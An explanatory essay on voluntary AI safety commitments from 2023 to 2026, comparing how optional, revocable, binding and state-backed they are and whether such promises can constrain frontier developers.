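# Optional, revocable and non-binding commitments in AI governance: what these properties mean and whether they can constrain powerful actors

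## The main voluntary commitments on AI and who made them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required its maker to give. Since 2023, much of the governance of advanced artificial intelligence has relied on such promises, especially in the United States, where Congress has not agreed on a general law for the most capable models. The promises come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, so a promise about "frontier models" applies to different models from one year to the next, and sometimes to different companies.

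The four most important texts are the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, the US "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026, and the Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation published on 4 December 2026. Governments convened the companies for the first three, and a king convened them for the fourth.

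### Why governments asked for promises before laws

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the Biden White House's 2023 document setting out companies' voluntary commitments, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says that managing AI's risks will require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Companies could begin acting on the commitments without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

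Legislating was also technically difficult, because a law that requires safe models has to define how to measure safety, and in 2023 there were no settled methods for doing so. The White House text describes the testing of models for dangerous abilities as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Most of the people who could do that testing worked for the companies, which also held the models. President Trump gave a version of this reason in 2026, when he told reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for an outsider to examine (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

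The two administrations differ on what should follow the promises. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball describes the September 2026 agreement as a substitute for federal legislation that Trump opposes and that Congress is deadlocked on. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O’Brien), written shortly after the July 2023 announcement, said the commitments could become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

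### July 2023: eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, which it grouped under safety, security and trust.

The two safety commitments cover testing and information sharing. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outside experts for "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, for every major public release. They agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, bias, and a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself. They also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

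On security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Each company agreed to limit access to employees who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.

The remaining four promises, on trust, vary more in how easily outsiders can check them. The companies would develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. They would also "prioritize" research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. It is fairly easy to check whether a company published a report, but much harder to judge whether it gave research enough priority.

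Two clauses limit the scope and duration of these promises. Promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, which excludes OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 but includes their successors. The companies also "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text gives no calendar date and no procedure for deciding whether a later regulation meets that condition.

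Ee and O'Brien noted that the watermarking promise covers audio and images but apparently not text. They also noted that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights. Meta had allowed this for some of its most advanced models, but most of the other companies were wary of it. The preamble refers to a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but a company could run every test, find a serious danger, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight numbered promises.

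Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

### May 2024: Seoul and the safety framework

The next set of commitments mainly added a link between test results and release decisions. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the host governments of the UK and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to their *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). No single legislature could have passed a law for all sixteen, which were the seven companies from the White House list and nine others: Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and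 IBM and xAI of the United States.

One paragraph of the Seoul text repeats the eight promises of 2023 in condensed form, as "current best practices". The new undertaking was that each organisation would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the Seoul text it has to contain roughly the following:

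- an assessment of risk before a model's release and, "as appropriate", before and during its training
- thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduces it
- an account of the mitigations the developer will use to stay within those levels
- a procedure for the case where a model reaches a threshold

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could substantially help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that the model can do this. The developer then trains the model to refuse, adds filters that catch requests on the subject, and tightens security so that nobody can steal the weights and remove the filters. Finally, it estimates the risk again and may go ahead if the remaining risk is below the threshold.

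The strongest clause applies if the developer cannot bring the risk below the threshold. "In the extreme", the organisations commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers development as well as release, so on its face a company could have to stop a training run, or not begin one.

The Seoul text leaves nearly all of these judgments to the developer. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under the accountability heading, the organisations agreed only to internal duties, which are to assign roles and resources and to keep reviewing their own governance. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. They agreed to be open about how they carry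 out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society.

Because the science is still developing, the signatories also allowed that their approaches "may evolve in the future". An organisation that changes its approach has to publish the change and its reasons.

### September 2026: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

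By 2026 the Trump administration had begun to ask more of developers. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Pressure grew over the following months. Duball mentions calls from developers themselves to slow frontier work and a surge in cybersecurity incidents involving AI, above all the hack of Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action.

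On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with the president, six companies signed the Joint Commitment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Some reports list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.) The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the agreement as four layers, and Duball fills in some of the detail:

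1. Controls. Each company adopts internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
2. Internal monitoring. The company gives its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems.
3. Independent audits. Outside evaluators assess the company against broad requirements.
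4. Board oversight. An independent committee at board level reviews reports on how the controls are progressing.

All four points are about who monitors a model and who reports to whom. As these accounts describe them, none includes the core promise of the Seoul text, which was to hold a model back at some level of risk.

The administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond if someone misused frontier models. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

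As part of the follow-up, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The companies will hire the auditors themselves (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

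News reports differ on whether to call these deadlines binding. LaCasse writes that they are, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor on "official deadlines" within a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse also writes that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline, so "nonbinding" fits the known facts better.

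### December 2026: the Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of AI companies to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. According to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

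The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists the headings of the ten principles. They open with the view that AI is "an essential engine of human progress" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Under the principles, AI must serve people and the environment, and it should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it can and should widen opportunities for fulfilling work and for education. One principle extends the rest to the physical world as well as the digital. Two are about power: "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the guidelines also tell developers to address the technology's unintended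 consequences, including "potential existential risks".

These headings state values, whereas the Seoul signatories were named companies that committed to publishing a framework by a particular date. The Ditchley Foundation writes that the aim is to frame "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices", not to prescribe a regulatory system.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The organiser's announcement supports Faisal's account, since it presents the companies as participants who helped develop the text. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomes the principles, which is a looser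 endorsement than a signature.

### The companies and what each actor controls

The table below shows which companies appear in each text at its launch. Some of the lists grew later.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | signed | signed | signed | contributed |
| Meta | signed | signed | signed | not named |
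| Amazon, Microsoft | signed | signed | no | contributed |
| Inflection | signed | signed | no | not named |
| xAI | no | signed | signed | not named |
| Nvidia | no | no | signed | contributed |
| Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | no | signed | no | not named |

A developer decides what to train, which tests to run, when to release a model and, until then, what outsiders may see. It gives up control of the model if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and the developer cannot recall them.

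Nvidia's main power comes from designing the processors on which most developers train and run their models. Its choices about whom to supply, within the limits of export law, affect who can work at the frontier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centres that hold such processors and rent them to other companies. Faisal observes that the firms behind the Dumfries House text together build most of the world's leading models and the chips that run them.

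Investors control the capital that frontier developers need in very large amounts. None of the four texts gives them a role as investors, although several signatories are also investors. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Investors do get information about risk. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball, who cites Reuters.

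Unlike these companies, governments can pass laws and punish people for breaking them. A US president can issue executive orders and direct federal agencies, but only Congress can pass a federal statute. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that advances in the technology had made the House's earlier legislative proposals on AI obsolete. State legislatures have passed narrower laws, for example on chatbots and automated decisions. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice that accompanies binding legislation. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the Group of 20 large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester. King Charles cannot legislate on any of this. The Ditchley Foundation's director, James Arroyo, said the king contributed "his unique convening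 power" to the Dumfries House text.

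## Optional, revocable, non-binding and non-sovereign: four separate properties

News reports have described the Joint Commitment of September 2026 in terms that are hard to reconcile. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) uses both "morally binding" and "voluntary" in its headline, then quotes a description of the result as "almost like a constitution". A constitution is not voluntary for the people who live under it, and courts in most countries can enforce it.

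Part of the trouble is the word "voluntary", which people use for at least four different properties of a promise. Each property answers its own question:

- May an actor stay out? If it can decline to join without breaking any rule, the instrument is optional.
- Can someone change or end the commitment after its maker has given it? If so, the commitment is revocable, and one has to add by whom.
- Is breach a legal wrong? If breach is not in itself a legal wrong, the commitment is non-binding.
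- Does a state's power to command stand behind it? If neither the instrument nor the body behind it has that power, the instrument is non-sovereign.

A commitment can be optional even when there is strong pressure to make it. A chief executive whom the president invites to sign something may find it very hard to refuse, but refusing breaks no rule. The definition of "non-binding" includes the words "in itself" because a company that breaks a non-binding promise while telling its customers or investors that it is keeping it may commit a separate legal wrong, such as deception, by making that false statement. The broken promise is then only evidence that the statement was false.

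### Contracts, treaties, statutes and standards

A client and a builder are free not to sign a contract with each other. Once they have signed one, a builder who walks off the site breaches it, and a court can order compensation. A contract is therefore optional to enter but binding afterwards. Similarly, a company that was free not to make a promise is not necessarily free to break it.

A treaty can be optional, binding and revocable by each party. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other states could choose whether to join, and France and China never did. The ban is binding law for the states that joined, but each may withdraw by giving the others three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

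The notice period shows why withdrawing from a commitment differs from breaking it. A state that announces its withdrawal still breaks the treaty if it explodes a bomb in the air the next week. If it waits until the three months are over, it does not break the treaty, and the other parties have had time to respond. A looser exit clause can almost erase this difference. If a company promises to test its models "unless we decide otherwise", it can never break the promise, because any failure to test also counts as a decision not to test. American courts call such a promise illusory and generally refuse to treat it as one side of a contract.

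Whether a rule is revocable depends on whether one is subject to it or has the power to repeal it. If Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, a factory owner cannot opt out of the cap or suspend it, exceeding it is illegal, and the state can punish the owner. For the owner, the statute has none of the four properties. For Congress, it is revocable, because Congress can repeal it next year.

A private standard can start with no state behind it and acquire legal force later. The main card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council that writes security rules for anyone who handles card payments. The council cannot fine or imprison a shopkeeper, but a shop that wants to accept cards has to sign a contract with a bank or payment firm, and that contract requires it to follow the council's rules. A shop that ignores the rules breaches the contract, which a state's courts will enforce.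 The standard is still non-sovereign, but the contract makes it binding on the shop.

Conversely, a head of state can sign a document without using the state's power. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order and the Joint Commitment, both about AI. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is a sovereign command, which agencies have to follow until a president revokes it. The Joint Commitment, which deals with biological weapons and models that hack, creates no new regulatory requirements.

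### Obligation, precision and delegation

Many international agreements fall between a statute and an informal promise. Political scientists who study them therefore needed finer distinctions than the four properties, which at first seem to be yes-or-no questions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales for how law-like an arrangement is.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule or commitment legally binds actors, so that others can judge their behaviour under the general rules and procedures of law. Legal obligation differs in kind from obligation that rests on coercion, courtesy or morality alone. A commitment that is only "morally binding" therefore counts as non-binding on this scale, however much weight its signatories privately give it.

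Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes about them and possibly make further rules.

The scales can vary independently. World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property score high on all three because they are binding and detailed, and a tribunal applies them. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority, and no court or agency decides whether a state has complied. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for security and human rights in Europe, was moderately precise. Its signatories stated that it was not legally binding and delegated little authority.

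Abbott and colleagues also discuss agreements that combine vague rules with strong delegation, citing the Sherman Act, the US competition statute of 1890. It forbids restraints of trade in very general words, but it works tolerably well because courts have spent more than a century deciding what those words mean. Many AI commitments also contain vague phrases, such as "as appropriate", which do less damage when an independent body interprets them than when interpretation is left to the company that made the promise.

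The obligation scale roughly measures bindingness by degree. Delegation overlaps with sovereign backing but differs from it, since a private arbitrator can have authority to settle a dispute without any state power of command. Precision corresponds to none of the four properties. The scales do not directly record whether an actor was free to stay out or is free to leave, so a classification of AI commitments needs both the scales and the properties.

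The definitions deliberately leave out a rule's effect and its stringency, or how much it demands. Abbott and colleagues did not count compliance as part of legalization, because doing so would make it impossible to ask whether more law-like rules produce more compliance. A declaration and a treaty can make the same demand and still differ greatly in how law-like they are. Abbott and colleagues also do not assume that harder law is better. Softer arrangements are easier to agree on, and they leave room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop, as with frontier AI.

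They also reject the idea that law requires a sovereign to enforce it. Almost no international institution would meet that requirement, yet states treat treaties as binding. Inside a country, a sovereign usually backs binding rules, which makes the two properties easy to confuse, but agreements between states are often binding without one.

### Protocols and statements of principle

Precision can mean careful wording, or it can mean a procedure. The second is what turns a statement of principle into a protocol. A protocol in this sense has named steps, triggers that start them, deadlines, and someone who receives the result. (Diplomats also use the word for a type of treaty.)

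The agreements on the ozone layer include one binding text with general duties and one with specific targets. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states accepted binding duties to protect the ozone layer, but most were worded so generally that they read more like encouragement. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set out in stages how far each country had to cut its use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, down to half the 1986 level from the middle of 1998, and required countries to report their figures to a secretariat. Both texts were binding, but the Protocol's targets and deadlines allowed an outsider with the figures to tell whether a country was late.

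One of the Dumfries House Principles is that "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". It is hard to disagree with, but also hard to break, because it sets no specific trigger, deadline or recipient. A company could turn it into a protocol by specifying what happens if a test shows that a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen. The head of safety would have to send the result to a named committee of the board within five working days, and nobody could release the model until the committee had decided in writing. Without a specific trigger, the company could always claim that the moment to act had not come. Without a deadline, nobody could distinguish a dropped step from one still under way. Without a named recipient, the result could stay with the team that produced it.

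A protocol need not have legal force. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the word for companies' own safety frameworks, of which METR counted twelve. These frameworks contain tests and steps for responding to them. Accountability, including the recipient in the list above, was less developed at first than these steps. Three of the policies included an intention "to explore" oversight by third parties or boards.

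Many documents mix the two forms. In the 2023 White House commitments, the promise to report on new models has a trigger (the release), a step and a recipient (the public), but no deadline. The promise to "prioritize" research has none of these. In the press accounts of September 2026, the Joint Commitment has steps and recipients but no dates. LaCasse reports that on 3 December the White House task force and the companies agreed on separate deadlines for some of the steps. That brings the arrangement closer to a protocol, although nobody knows what would happen if a company missed a deadline.

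### Four AI commitments compared

The table compares four instruments on the properties and the scales. The table's company framework is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which Anthropic has since revised. That version required new tests at least every three months, and sooner if "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, had grown fourfold. The results went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created with the power to choose some of the company's directors.

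| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 version | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional? | Yes. Seven companies agreed, and the others broke no rule by staying out. | Yes. Sixteen organisations agreed, and any of them could have declined. | Yes. No law called for such a policy. | Yes. Six companies signed; Amazon and Microsoft did not. |
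| Revocable by its maker? | Unclear. The companies "intend" it to last until regulation arrives, and there is no procedure for leaving earlier. | In part. Signatories may change their approach if they publish the reasons. There is no clause on leaving. | Yes. The board may amend it after consulting the trust. | Unclear. Press accounts mention neither an end date nor a way out. |
| Non-binding? | Yes. The text presents the promises as voluntary. | Yes, for the same reason. | Yes. It was a company's policy for itself. | Yes. "Morally binding" creates no legal duty. |
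| Non-sovereign? | Yes. The White House published the list but ordered nothing. | Yes. Two governments announced it, and neither can punish a signatory under it. | Yes. A private company wrote it. | Yes, although the president signed it. |
| Obligation | Low. The companies "commit", but not in law. | Low. The same verb, again without legal force. | Low. Only the company could hold itself to the policy. | Low. The administration announced no enforcement. |
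| Precision | Mixed. Publishing a report is a clear duty; giving research priority is not. | Medium. There was a date for publishing a framework, but each signatory sets its own thresholds. | Fairly high. Fixed intervals decided when to test. | Fairly low. It names four layers but does not define a "robust" control. |
| Delegation | Very low. The companies promised to join a forum for shared standards, which they could run themselves. | Low. Outsiders may contribute, and the signatory decides. | Low. The results went to bodies within the company's own governance. | Low to moderate. Outside auditors assess the controls but cannot order a change. |

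Some of these entries are open to argument, and revocability for the 2023 commitments is the hardest to fill in. No federal regulation had replaced those commitments by 2024, so a company that left that year would have acted against its stated intention. But "intend" is weaker than "promise", and the text has no rule for leaving early. The Joint Commitment has a similar gap. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), its signatories wrote that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law, and that they are committed to them whether or not a law requires it. That is a reason to expect the promise to last, but it does not explain how a company would end it.

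Reports also differ on how strongly the Joint Commitment is worded. webindia123 writes that the document "mandates" the four layers, while Mascellino reports that companies "should" establish them. The signed text includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a promise, which is stronger than a recommendation, but a mandate would have to come from someone with the authority to issue it.

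The four instruments are nearly identical in the top half of the table. All are optional, non-binding and non-sovereign, so calling them "voluntary" doesn't distinguish them. They differ more in precision and delegation. Anthropic's policy was the most precise, and the Joint Commitment delegates the most to outsiders, since each company has to engage an independent auditor or evaluator.

The value of that delegation depends on what the auditor measures. According to webindia123 and Mascellino, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and write common standards, which might eventually give auditors a firmer benchmark, though the companies would write those standards themselves.

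Ranking the commitments by stringency gives yet another order. The promise to hold back a model, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments obtained at Seoul, demands more than the Joint Commitment, even though the Seoul signatories gave outsiders a smaller role in checking compliance.

An instrument's place in the table can also change while its wording stays the same. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. For those companies, a framework is no longer optional, non-binding or non-sovereign, because the state requires it and can enforce it. It is still revocable, because the company may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

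### Two meanings of "revocable"

In the table, "revocable" means that the maker of a promise can change or withdraw it. The word also commonly means that people can take back a power that they, or someone acting for them, have granted. For example, shareholders can vote out a director, and the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw its approval of a medicine, after which the manufacturer may no longer sell it.

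These two meanings of "revocable" have nearly opposite consequences. A company that revokes its own promise gains freedom, because the promise limited what it could do, whereas revoking a grant of power reduces what the holder may do. If a company describes its arrangements as "fully revocable", readers may be reassured that the public can stop the company, when the company means that it can stop keeping its promise.

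The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people what to do or not to do, from secondary rules, which confer powers to create, change or end primary rules. Abbott and colleagues also use this distinction. "Test every new model" is a primary rule, while "The board may amend this policy" is a secondary rule. To find out what "revocable" means in a given text, one can look for its secondary rules and see who holds the powers they confer.

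Revoking a grant also requires that somebody made one. *The Concept of International Delegation* defines international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states. When states have given a body powers, it is at least clear who might take them back. A frontier AI developer, however, hires researchers and buys or rents processors, and no US law requires it to obtain a licence before it trains a model. The public did not grant the developer the power to train models, so there is no permission to withdraw unless a legislature first requires one.

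None of the four instruments in the table creates such a permission. The Seoul signatories may revise their own approaches, Anthropic's board could amend the company's policy, and the companies in the Joint Commitment will meet to update their own standards. The texts give governments, customers and members of the public no power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model they think is too dangerous.

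## Constraint: when a promise changes what a powerful actor does

An instrument constrains an actor if it makes the actor behave differently than it would have otherwise. A promise can therefore constrain a developer that nobody has the power to stop, if the developer holds back because it promised to. Identifying this effect requires a comparison with what the same company, with the same rivals and customers, would have done if it had promised nothing, which nobody can observe.

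Compliance is easier to see than constraint, because it only requires comparing a company's conduct with the text of its promise. Either can occur without the other. Suppose one company already tests all its models for their ability to help with pathogens, and then promises to keep doing so. It complies fully, but the promise hasn't changed what it does. Without a promise, a second company would have tested none of its ten models this year. It promises to test all ten and tests six. It has broken its promise, but the promise still led to six tests.

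### Why good compliance can mean little

In the early 1990s several scholars of international agreements, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. The scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic upheaval. On this view, clearer rules, help for governments and more transparent conduct improve compliance, while punishment makes little difference.

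Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The article compares states to school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

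Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Several famous arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing level. The second treaty in the series left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. A precisely worded agreement can also be shallow. Downs and colleagues cite research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that polluters had been prepared to make the Montreal Protocol's cuts voluntarily.

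Measuring depth requires estimating what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The later START treaty looks deep because it cut US and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union then collapsed, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. A similar problem arises with AI companies. Their models and testing methods change so quickly that it is hard to infer from last year's practice what they would have done this year without a commitment.

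Compliance in the early years of an AI promise can be especially uninformative. As long as no model comes near a developer's risk threshold, the developer gives up nothing by keeping the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, and a company that intends to break the promise complies just as well as one that would keep it whatever the sacrifice. The promise requires a developer to act differently than it otherwise would only when a model crosses the threshold.

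### Easy promises as practice

A shallow promise may still be worth having if it leads to a deeper one. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks the other not paying. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each payment gives the other a reason to continue. Similarly, two AI companies might exchange test results on one danger, and then on several, before agreeing to anything that could delay a release.

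California offers some evidence for this. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the state's 2025 act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Much of the act codifies practices that the large companies already claimed to follow, and Anthropic endorsed it partly for that reason. The earlier promises probably made the law easier to write and harder for companies to oppose. They also meant that the law required little change from these companies when it passed. Its main effect on them may come later, if one of them wants to drop a practice and would now face a penalty for doing so.

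Downs and colleagues agree that cooperation may begin with easy agreements, but argue that deeper ones have usually needed stronger enforcement. They point to world trade. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. When states agreed on more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. Easy promises did lead to harder ones, but the parties also strengthened the penalties. California likewise added fines to practices that had been voluntary.

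### Why a company might keep a promise that no court will enforce

Suppose a company announces that outside experts will test each new model for a month before release. A government postpones a bill because of the announcement, and a bank chooses the company's model over a competitor's. Then a rival prepares a launch, and the company is tempted to skip the testing. If it does and the news gets out, the government may revive the bill and the bank may demand stricter terms in its next contract. People who had nothing to do with the testing may also start to doubt the company's other statements. A company that foresees all this may keep its promise even though no court would enforce it.

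Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a powerful way to commit oneself, and sometimes the only way, but he added that it requires publicity. Others have to know what the actor promised and what it did. Such a pledge therefore works better for visible acts, such as publishing a report, than for how a company uses an unreleased model. Vague wording also weakens the pledge, because the actor can back down without visibly breaking it.

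Employees can make a breach more visible and more damaging to the company, because they know things that outsiders do not and the most skilled researchers can easily find work at a competitor. Some are also willing to speak publicly about the speed of AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier companies urged the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace development. But signing a joint appeal to a government is much safer than accusing one's own employer of a breach, so the statement does not show that staff would make such an accusation. California's act is meant to reduce the risk of speaking up by requiring confidential channels for safety concerns and forbidding retaliation.

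Customers and investors have narrower interests. A hospital that buys access to a model cares whether it gives accurate answers and keeps records private. If the developer secretly skips a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, the product still works as well for the hospital, which has little reason to look into it. Investors care about lawsuits and scandals that could reduce the value of their shares, but they also gain when the company gets ahead of its rivals. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors worry about the cost of compliance, while others see good governance as a sign of long-term stability.

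#### Tying one's own hands

A company that stakes its reputation can still break its promise if it accepts the damage. It can go further by changing its incentives in advance. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Insisting that he will not pay more doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

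Schelling described such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and the essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it used during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations. The idea applies to promises as well as to bargaining positions. For example, being open to lawsuits allows a company to borrow money, even though it looks like a burden, because lenders can sue if the company does not repay them.

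An AI developer could bind itself in a similar way by depositing a large sum with an independent body, which would give the money away if it found a breach. This would work only to the extent that the body refused to renegotiate. Schelling notes that the seller in the house example can offer the third person a small payment to cancel the bet. A developer whose own board can waive the penalty is bound even less, because it needs nobody else's consent.

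### When breach pays

Everything an actor expects to lose by breaking a commitment, including trust, staff, customers, capital and legal safety, makes up its cost of breach. For a single decision, one can compare this cost with the gain. Let G be the gain from breach, p the chance that others detect it, and L the loss if they do. Breach does not pay when

G < p × L

In a hypothetical example, a company would gain 2 by skipping a test it had promised to run, would lose 5 if anyone found out, and faces a 30 percent chance of detection. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the promise fails. The promise would hold if the chance of detection rose above 40 percent, the loss rose above about 6.7, or the gain fell below 1.5.

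International rules on oil pollution changed both p and L. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. After 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can check in port. States could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect, according to research by Ronald Mitchell that Downs and colleagues cite. Because states enforced the rule, the case supports the arithmetic more than it supports voluntary promises.

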